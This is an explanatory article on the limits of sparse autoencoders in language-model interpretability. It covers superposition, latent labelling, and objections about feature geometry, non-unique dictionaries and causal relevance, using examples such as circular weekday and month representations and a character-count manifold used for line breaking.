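# Limitations of sparse autoencoders: feature geometry, non-unique decompositions and causal relevance

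## What a sparse autoencoder does and what was hoped of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. At each layer, a language model holds a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). An SAE rewrites such a vector as the sum of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. People can often recognise what an entry responds to, such as Arabic script or the language of court cases. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from the computations inside it. Some early users also hoped that the dictionary would turn out to be a list of the basic units with which the model computes, a hope that critics dispute.

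### Neurons, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer for one token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, an activation in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) has 512 entries. Interpretability researchers started by trying to read models neuron by neuron, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model and found a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing only that it is active tells you very little about the text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

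SAEs are based on two hypotheses about features, which are properties of the input that the model itself represents or uses. The linear representation hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two claims: a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, and the length of each vector gives the intensity of its concept. In the weak version of the hypothesis, some concepts are represented this way, and in the strong version, all of them are. According to the same review, the strong version is false for at least some models.

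A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually orthogonal directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. This causes interference, since a strong signal along one direction also registers along its neighbours. A model can tolerate the interference if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any given piece of text, because two neighbours are then seldom present together. On this account, a polysemantic neuron is a dimension onto which several unrelated feature directions happen to project.

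Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case in which a model has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token for four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that kind correctly but must guess among three tokens for the rest, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

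Bricken and colleagues left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations afterwards. Older techniques such as principal component analysis can't resolve superposition, because they find at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning can find more, and an SAE is an approximate form of it that takes less compute. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself can't access.

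### From activation to latents and back

The units of an SAE are its latents. Many papers call them features too, which invites confusion between what the SAE has learned and what the model uses, and whether the two coincide is exactly the point in dispute. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the two halves of the network with a pair of equations. In slightly different symbols, these are

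$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})=\sigma(\mathbf{E}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation with $n$ entries, and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ has $m$ entries, one per latent. The number $m$ is the dictionary size, and it is usually much larger than $n$. Training adjusts the matrices $\mathbf{E}$ and $\mathbf{D}$ and the constant vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, which are called biases. The encoder, in the first line, computes a score for each latent, and the function $\sigma$ turns most of the scores into zeros. The decoder multiplies the value of each remaining latent by that latent's decoder direction, which is a column of $\mathbf{D}$, and adds up the results and the bias to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Researchers keep the language model frozen and adjust only the SAE, over millions or billions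 of activations, to make a loss small. In the basic version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Ideally the penalty would be on L0, the average number of latents active on one input, but gradient descent can't minimise a count directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the sum is used instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also fixes the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

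As an invented example, suppose activations have three entries and the SAE has four latents, with decoder directions (1, 0, 0) for legal language, (0, 1, 0) for French, (0, 0, 1) for poetry and (−0.6, −0.8, 0) for computer code. Four directions in three dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, so this is a small case of superposition. Let the encoder use the same four directions, set all biases to zero, and let $\sigma$ replace negative scores with zero. A token in a French contract produces the activation (4, 3, 0).

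- The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets the scores 4, 3, 0 and −4.8.
- After $\sigma$ the latents have the values 4, 3, 0 and 0, so two of them are active.
- The decoder computes 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 0), a perfect reconstruction.

With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If every encoder bias drops to −0.05, the active latents fall to 3.95 and 2.95. The squared error rises to 0.005, but the penalty falls to 0.69, so the total drops to 0.695. Training therefore favors a slightly wrong reconstruction over the exact one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give this shrinkage as one reason for abandoning the penalty.

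The common variants differ mainly in $\sigma$. A ReLU SAE, as in the example, sets negative scores to zero and relies on the penalty for sparsity. A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues favour, keeps the $k$ largest values on each input, zeroes the rest, and needs only the reconstruction term. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, an average of $k$ per input, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns thresholds, leaves values above them unchanged, and zeroes values below them.

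### How people label a latent

Training produces latents without labels. Researchers most often label a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises to 98 per cent where the latent's value exceeds 5 and falls to 25 per cent where it is barely active. A label based on the texts that activate a latent most can therefore be much less accurate when the latent is weakly active.

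Nobody can describe millions of latents by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description. It then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and the latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, one described as "instances of the letter 'W'" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one described as legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the latents scored higher than neurons and features from the older decomposition methods in early layers, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last.

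These scores can also be high for descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" still gets a high score for this unit.

One can also label a latent by the outputs it promotes. Multiplying its decoder direction through the model's remaining weights gives an estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how much the latent raises or lowers that token's chances of coming next. The tokens that the Arabic latent promotes most are mostly pieces of Arabic characters. This calculation is a fair approximation in a one-layer model, where little computation follows the latent, but it is less reliable in a deep model, where many later layers can alter the latent's effect. Training does not force a latent's output-based label to agree with the label based on the inputs that activate it.

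### From thousands of latents to millions

Cunningham and colleagues published results on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed in October with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a single layer of 512 neurons. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's own activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Ready-made collections of SAEs also appeared in 2024, including *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which has 256 SAEs covering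 all 32 layers of the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

Besides wanting to study bigger models, researchers had a theoretical reason to train larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues had seen broad latents in small dictionaries split into several narrower ones in larger dictionaries (feature splitting). They conjectured that dictionary learning would return an idealised set of features if the dictionary size were unlimited, and called these the "true features" (their quotation marks). If that is right, a small dictionary is a coarse summary of a large one, and the exact size hardly matters. They did not claim to know whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

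Leask and colleagues later stated this hope more precisely. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no rival versions of the set), complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller units). A dictionary that fails one of these tests may still be useful, but its contents depend partly on the researcher's choices, such as the dictionary size.

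Researchers still use SAEs widely. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of language models and cite preprints from as late as September 2026, though a count of papers does not measure how much AI companies rely on SAEs in their own work. The uses include detecting answers that a source document does not support, looking for hidden backdoors, steering a model's reasoning and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Some uses have little to do with interpretability. One group removes information about a text's language from its embedding (a vector that summarises its meaning) to improve multilingual search. The basic method has changed little, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes it as an encoder, a decoder, a reconstruction loss and a sparsity constraint. Lamsiyah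 and colleagues recommend that someone who already knows what to look for begin with a supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. They see a stronger case for SAEs in open-ended discovery and in comparisons that use one vocabulary of features across many questions.

### The three objections

In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning the most popular family of methods of its kind and listed eight limitations of it. Three objections that stem from that list bear directly on the hope of finding canonical units.

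The first concerns feature geometry, the positions of feature directions relative to one another. An SAE represents an activation as a list of latents with no structure among them, but related features are not positioned at random. The days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle, which a list of seven latents doesn't show. Sharkey and colleagues think the seriousness of this omission depends on how much geometry one needs. It may be a fundamental problem for the approach if understanding a model requires the position of every feature relative to every other, but a list might be enough if only close neighbours matter.

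Second, larger dictionaries do not converge on one true decomposition. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that the larger ones add new latents, split old ones and merge separate ones, so they doubt that size alone will ever produce canonical units. The French contract shows how merging can lower the penalty. A fifth latent for "French legal text", with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), would reconstruct (4, 3, 0) alone with a value of 5. Its penalty would be 0.5, compared with 0.7 for separate law and French latents.

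The third objection is that a latent may play no causal role in the model's computation. The loss compares an activation with its reconstruction and does not measure how later layers use it. A latent could therefore describe a regularity in the text that the activations encode but later layers ignore. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 and responded by removing and amplifying latents, which changed the output in ways that fitted the labels. Such tests leave another problem unresolved. Sharkey and colleagues point out that SAEs decompose the inputs and outputs of a model's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights.

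SAEs also have practical problems. Training them takes a lot of compute, because the dictionary for one layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Many latents also die during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were alive at the end of training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die without countermeasures, which reduced the figure to 7 per cent in their 16-million-latent SAE. Better engineering can fix these problems, but all three objections would still apply.

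## The information held in the arrangement of feature directions

A finished SAE gives a researcher a list of latents, each with a description and the tokens on which it fires. In the 2024 post *SAE Feature Geometry Is Outside the Superposition Hypothesis*, Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that a model also needs the relative positions of its feature directions, which even a flawless list would leave out.

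### Rebuilding an activation space from a list

Mendel starts from the idea that if you understand an activation space, you should be able to explain it to someone else in concepts you both grasp, well enough for them to build a space that works equally well. An SAE researcher would describe every feature and record when and how strongly each one fires, but would say only that the feature directions outnumber the dimensions and are otherwise random. Under the superposition hypothesis, directions overlap because there are too many of them to all be orthogonal, so the overlap between any particular pair means nothing. The other person would therefore draw a random direction for each feature and, for each input, add up the directions of the active features.

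Mendel assumes an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly, with latents that each respond to exactly one thing and descriptions that predict each latent's firing without error. The copy then has the same features, active on the same inputs. Mendel argues that it still holds much less information than the original and would be harder for a model to use, because the features are in the wrong positions relative to one another. Rotating the whole space rigidly would do no harm if the later weights rotated with it, but drawing each direction independently destroys the angles between them.

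Mendel says that fixing this by handing over the SAE's decoder matrix, which contains the feature directions, breaks the rules because neither person would understand the matrix. For the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, it holds about 67 million numbers. If such a table counted as an explanation, so would the language model's own weights, which are also enough to reproduce its activations.

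The days of the week show what information is lost. Suppose a model spaces seven weekday directions evenly around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. On the circle, the cosine depends only on how many days separate the pair. Real weekday activations also share a common component, so the third column adds a shared component whose length equals the circle's radius.

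| Days apart | Circle | Circle plus a shared component | Random directions in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 | about 0, standard deviation 0.036 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.39 | about 0, standard deviation 0.036 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.05 | about 0, standard deviation 0.036 |

GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, and the cosines between random directions in that space have a standard deviation of 1/√768. If the weekday directions were random, Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. If the days are evenly spaced in order around a circle, a single rotation by 51.4 degrees turns every day into the next one, and half that rotation lands between two days. A model could also learn to turn a random Monday direction into a random Tuesday direction, but it would need a separate association for each day, and the space between two days would have no meaning. Mendel stresses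 that the order of the real weekday directions is the interesting discovery. It would be much less surprising to find that they resemble one another or share a subspace.

Mendel's other main evidence comes from maps made with UMAP, an algorithm that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. In a UMAP of the decoder directions, related latents group together, for example in a cluster that has something to do with the San Francisco Bay Area. If descriptions and firing patterns captured everything important, the map should look like random scatter. Feature splitting also supports Mendel's argument, since it ties a latent's location to its meaning. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues that also found structure among SAE directions at several scales. The maps are weaker evidence than the circles,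 though. UMAP distorts distances, so it is better at showing that neighbours are related than at showing larger shapes, and a label like "Bay Area" doesn't explain the arrangement within the cluster.

### Circles in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

The weekday circle comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), which had circulated in an earlier version. Anyone can plot two unrelated numbers against each other, so Engels and colleagues first had to define when a two-dimensional pattern is a single feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

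- The groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that $a$ and $b$ are never active together. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. A continuous circle is an example. However it is rotated, its horizontal and vertical coordinates are not independent, since one must be zero when the other is at its maximum, and both are active at almost every point.

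Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekday cluster has a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Seven separate points can't have a mixture index close to zero, even for an irreducible feature, because a line through any two of them takes in two sevenths of the data if all days are equally common. Points between the days would lower the index. Mistral 7B, an open model, does produce such points, with "very early" on a given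 day lying towards the previous day on the circle and "very late" towards the next.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations from each group's latents alone and examined the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another showed the months and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups by a combination of the two indices, these three came 9th, 15th and 28th. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral. They did not find many other shapes that they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions or whether the clustering method misses them. The procedure supports Mendel's complaint, because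 the researchers found the circles only by comparing decoder directions, which a list of descriptions omits.

To check whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts right, Mistral 7B got 31 and 125, and GPT-2 got 8 and 10, which is about what guessing would give. GPT-2's activations contain the same circles, so a model can contain a circle without being able to use it for this task.

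The researchers moved the day on the circle in Mistral and Llama and recorded how the answer changed. They reduced the activation at the day's token to its first five principal components and fitted a linear probe to map these onto a unit circle. They then moved the point from one day's position to another's, such as from Monday's to Friday's, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model gets the day from the circle, "two days from Monday" should now give Sunday. Across 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months, editing the circle in early layers had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation at that token. Mistral's answers when the point was placed at arbitrary positions in the plane suggested that the angle encodes the day.

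The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task with a probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day in the SAE's plane put the new answer 2.01 logits ahead of the old one, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each next token). At layer 6, the same SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 gave the two answers about equal logits. This suggests that the SAE's latents, as a group, captured something more stable across layers than the probe did.

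These interventions show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they compute the answer by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't compute it that way. They recovered the circle at the token that names the day or month. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

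At layer 18 the model adds ordinary numbers instead. For "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain addition questions, the model gave the predicted number (or that number plus 100) in over 60 per cent of cases and never gave a month. The model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal arithmetic. So this calculation depends on how directions are arranged, but the model does not use the circle of twelve months to add.

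### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first put online by Anthropic in October 2025) studies a more elaborate case. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, compare the total with the line width and determine whether the next word will fit.

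The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose dictionary spans several layers, to find ten latents that respond to the number of characters so far, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Such a curve is a feature manifold, a low-dimensional and usually curved set of activations along which a continuous quantity varies.

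Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve serves the model better than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. On a line, 150 positions must be far enough apart to survive noise, so the vectors for high counts would have to be enormously longer than those for low counts. A model can also rotate a curve, whereas it can only stretch and shift a line. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. Squeezing the curve into six dimensions causes what they call ringing, in which the cosine similarity between two counts falls below zero and then rises above it again as the counts move apart. For single latents this is interference, but it follows a regular pattern that random directions would lack.

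The model uses the rotation. It represents the line width on a second curve, and in the residual stream the two curves are only loosely aligned, with cosines of at most about 0.25 between a count and a width. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens by matching them against one another) transforms both curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Its response doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads have different offsets, and the sum of their outputs gives a precise estimate of the number remaining.

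The model's late layers represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in orthogonal subspaces. This lets one flat boundary separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, the boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the curve affects the output. Deleting its subspace from an early layer had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt that had reached 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count, only within the subspace's six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

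The latents were still useful. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to do without them and made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They treat the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object, but say that the latents impose a "complexity tax" by breaking it into many pieces. However, the geometric description took a lot of researchers' time, and it was feasible because a character count is a known quantity with an obvious scale. A simple formula for the shape may also not hold across the whole range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares activations from a similar task with a fixed helix, and over counts from 20 to 300 the helix accounts for only 18 per cent of the variance in the base model.

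### Widening the linear representation hypothesis

One can accommodate circles and curves by allowing features to have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose this themselves. In their version an activation is a sum

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i \mathbf{V}_i \mathbf{f}_i$$

in which a feature $\mathbf{f}_i$ may have several coordinates, and the matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ places it in a small subspace that is nearly orthogonal to the others. If every feature has one coordinate, this is the familiar hypothesis. The weekdays now count as one two-dimensional feature, and their order around the circle is part of its description. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, adopt a similar version and define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. An on-off feature has a single value, a year is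 a point on a line segment, and a date is a point on a loop.

I think the wider hypothesis deals with the weekday circle but not with the whole objection.

An SAE still outputs one-dimensional latents, so someone has to work out which of them belong together. The hypothesis also assumes that different features occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so it doesn't explain why related features sit close together on Mendel's maps. Engels and colleagues call their evidence for the hypothesis preliminary.

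### How much of the geometry matters

Sharkey and colleagues left open whether an interpreter needs the relative positions of all feature directions or only those of close neighbours. A theorem by Modell and colleagues supports the view that close neighbours are enough. Suppose that when two values of a feature are a small distance $d$ apart, the cosine similarity of their directions is $g(d^2)$, where $g$ is smooth and decreasing. This rule need not hold for distant values. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, which for small $d$ is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. A short step of size $d$ in the feature's values therefore moves the activation by about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$, and adding up the steps gives the length of any path. The cosines between neighbours therefore determine all distances along the curve, up to the unit of measurement.

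In their results for GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distance along the curve matches a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than the number of years (OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019). On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. A list of latents with labels such as "years around 1990" would not show this spacing.

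Line breaking depends on more than the geometry among neighbouring features. The attention head that detects the end of a line depends on how the curve for counts relates to the curve for widths, and the final decision depends on two subspaces being orthogonal. But that work gives no evidence that the angle between a character count and an unrelated feature, such as Arabic script, matters. The evidence is consistent with an interpreter needing only the geometry among features that the same computation combines, though an SAE's list of latents doesn't show which features those are.

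### Geometry from the statistics of text

Another reply is that the list already contains the arrangement. The person rebuilding the space has every feature's firing pattern and could work out which features tend to occur together. If co-occurrence determines where the directions go, placing them at random made poor use of that information. Mendel considers letting the researcher specify correlations but is unsure whether anyone can claim to understand a huge correlation matrix. A later review of the post objects that this concession defeats the argument, because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves.

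Several groups have since shown how much geometry co-occurrence can produce. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often words appear near one another. These models learn the leading eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence matrix. For two months, the entry in this matrix depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. Each row for the months is then the previous row shifted by one place, and sines and cosines are eigenvectors of any such matrix. Month $j$ gets the coordinates

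$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\;\dots\right)$$

with amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ that shrink as the frequency rises. The first pair of coordinates traces a circle, and the later pairs add ripples.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted all co-occurrences between months from a matrix based on Wikipedia. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (the analysis left out May). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to restore the circle. This supports the reply from correlations, but correlations among the months alone don't fully explain the arrangement, which depends on a large part of the vocabulary.

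*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, transposing or inverting all the chords leaves the co-occurrence statistics of the 24 major and minor chords roughly unchanged. The theory predicts from this symmetry that the embeddings form interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and the predicted positions match the learned ones with a cosine similarity of 0.98 per chord. The match is weaker, at 0.55, for stars and other celestial objects in embeddings based on four astronomy books.

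These theories come close to passing Mendel's test. Both people can understand the short statement "co-occurrence depends only on the interval", and the second could rebuild the circle from it. The proofs apply to word embeddings, though, and the agreement with large language models is empirical. Language models also adjust to context. Karkada and colleagues found that the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

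Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that such an arrangement can help a network reconstruct its input. They trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The direction for "December" partly overlaps with the one for "Christmas", and this interference can help reconstruct "Christmas" when both words are present. The months again form a circle. When the autoencoder had only 200 dimensions, a UMAP plot showed clusters of verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers penalised large weights. The clusters on maps of real decoder directions may therefore arise partly because the network stores correlated features efficiently.

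The same work contains a counterexample to the reply. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data, but the network still arranged them as a map. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers removed everything from the embedding except the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22 per cent. This arrangement comes from what the task requires, and a table of correlations would not show it.

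### What a better theory might look like

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already touched on the problem. In its small networks, independent and equally important features form regular geometric shapes, while unequal or correlated features distort those shapes. The paper acknowledged that a comprehensive theory of the distorted cases was far off. Mendel sees three possible forms of progress.

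The most pessimistic possibility is that there is no general theory, and each structure, such as a circle or a tetrahedron, has its own explanation. Mendel finds this plausible but thinks it is much too early to conclude, and says a catalogue of common structures would be worth having even if it is true.

A more hopeful possibility is a theory that supplements superposition by keeping the dictionary of features and adding general concepts that describe where the directions lie. In 2024 the closest candidate was a tree, proposed at Anthropic, that connects latents across dictionary sizes by feature splitting, but it's hard to see how a tree could account for a circle. The symmetry theories now cover circles, open curves and maps with one principle, though Karkada and colleagues list the geometry of hierarchical concepts among the things that remain unexplained.

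Mendel gave substantial probability to the remaining possibility, that a new theory replaces superposition altogether. In a space where the distance between two sentences always matched the difference in their meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats, and a clustering algorithm would find both groups. The groups would be real, but they would result from how the space is organised rather than being its building blocks. If training an SAE is like clustering, its latents could be interpretable for the same reason, even if the model doesn't compute with them. Mendel added that such a replacement becomes less likely as SAEs improve, because any rival theory would also have to explain why they reconstruct activations so well with so few interpretable latents.

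## How a sparse autoencoder covers a curved set of activations

Feature manifolds such as the weekday circle are curved. An SAE can only add up straight directions, but it can still reconstruct a curve well in more than one way. Some ways leave the curve easy to see in the latents' values, while others break it into many small pieces.

### Two reconstructions of a circle

Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that each one has the form (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE has $n$ latents with evenly spaced decoder directions, and only one latent may be active on each input. The best choice is the latent whose direction is nearest. If that direction is an angle $\varphi$ away, the best value for the latent is $\cos\varphi$, and the reconstruction misses by $\sin\varphi$. The angle is never more than $\pi/n$, so the mean squared error is

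$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

For large $n$ this is about $3.3/n^2$, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

If two latents can be active at once, the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, because the four latents supply the positive and negative parts of the two coordinates. For example, an encoder with the same directions turns the activation at 30 degrees into the values 0.87, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (0.87, 0.5), the original activation.

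| Latents | Active at once | Mean squared error | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.182 | 81.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.050 | 95.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 0.006 | 99.4% |
| 4 | up to 2 | 0 | 100% |

The last two rows both show good reconstructions, but their latents look very different to a reader. Suppose the circle represents the time of day. In the dictionary of 24, each latent fires for one hour, and a label such as "around 3 pm" would describe it very accurately. But the active latent's value always lies between 0.99 and 1, so nearly all the information is in which latent fires. Nothing in the values shows that the hours form a ring, and a reader would guess this from the labels only because people already know about clocks.

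With the four latents, subtracting the values of opposite latents recovers cos θ and sin θ, and plotting those two numbers gives the circle. But the individual latents are harder to label, because each is active for half the day and two are active at almost any time. A method that labels and scores latents one at a time would therefore favour the dictionary that obscures the circle.

The basic training loss also favors 24 latents over four. The latents' values sum to an average of 1.00 per input with 24 latents and 1.27 with four. If the sparsity weight λ is 0.1 and we ignore shrinkage, the average loss is 0.105 with 24 latents and 0.127 with four. However, the 20 extra latents are then unavailable for other features.

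### Capturing a manifold with a few latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, work out when an SAE can represent a whole manifold compactly. Like Engels and colleagues, they write an activation as a sum of parts, which here are points from a few manifolds,

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{m}_i,\qquad \mathbf{m}_i\in\mathcal{M}_i$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds present on that input. A sentence about a cold Tuesday might contribute one point from a temperature curve and one from the weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this an additive mixture of manifolds, and don't claim that real networks follow it exactly. They use it because it lets them say precisely what success would mean.

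Their criterion is subspace capture. Suppose a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ lies in a flat subspace with $k$ dimensions. An SAE captures it at precision $\varepsilon$ if some fixed set $S^*$ of at most $k$ latents satisfies

$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S^*}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{M}$$

where $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the value of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction. The same few latents have to reconstruct every point, and their values then act as coordinates on the manifold.

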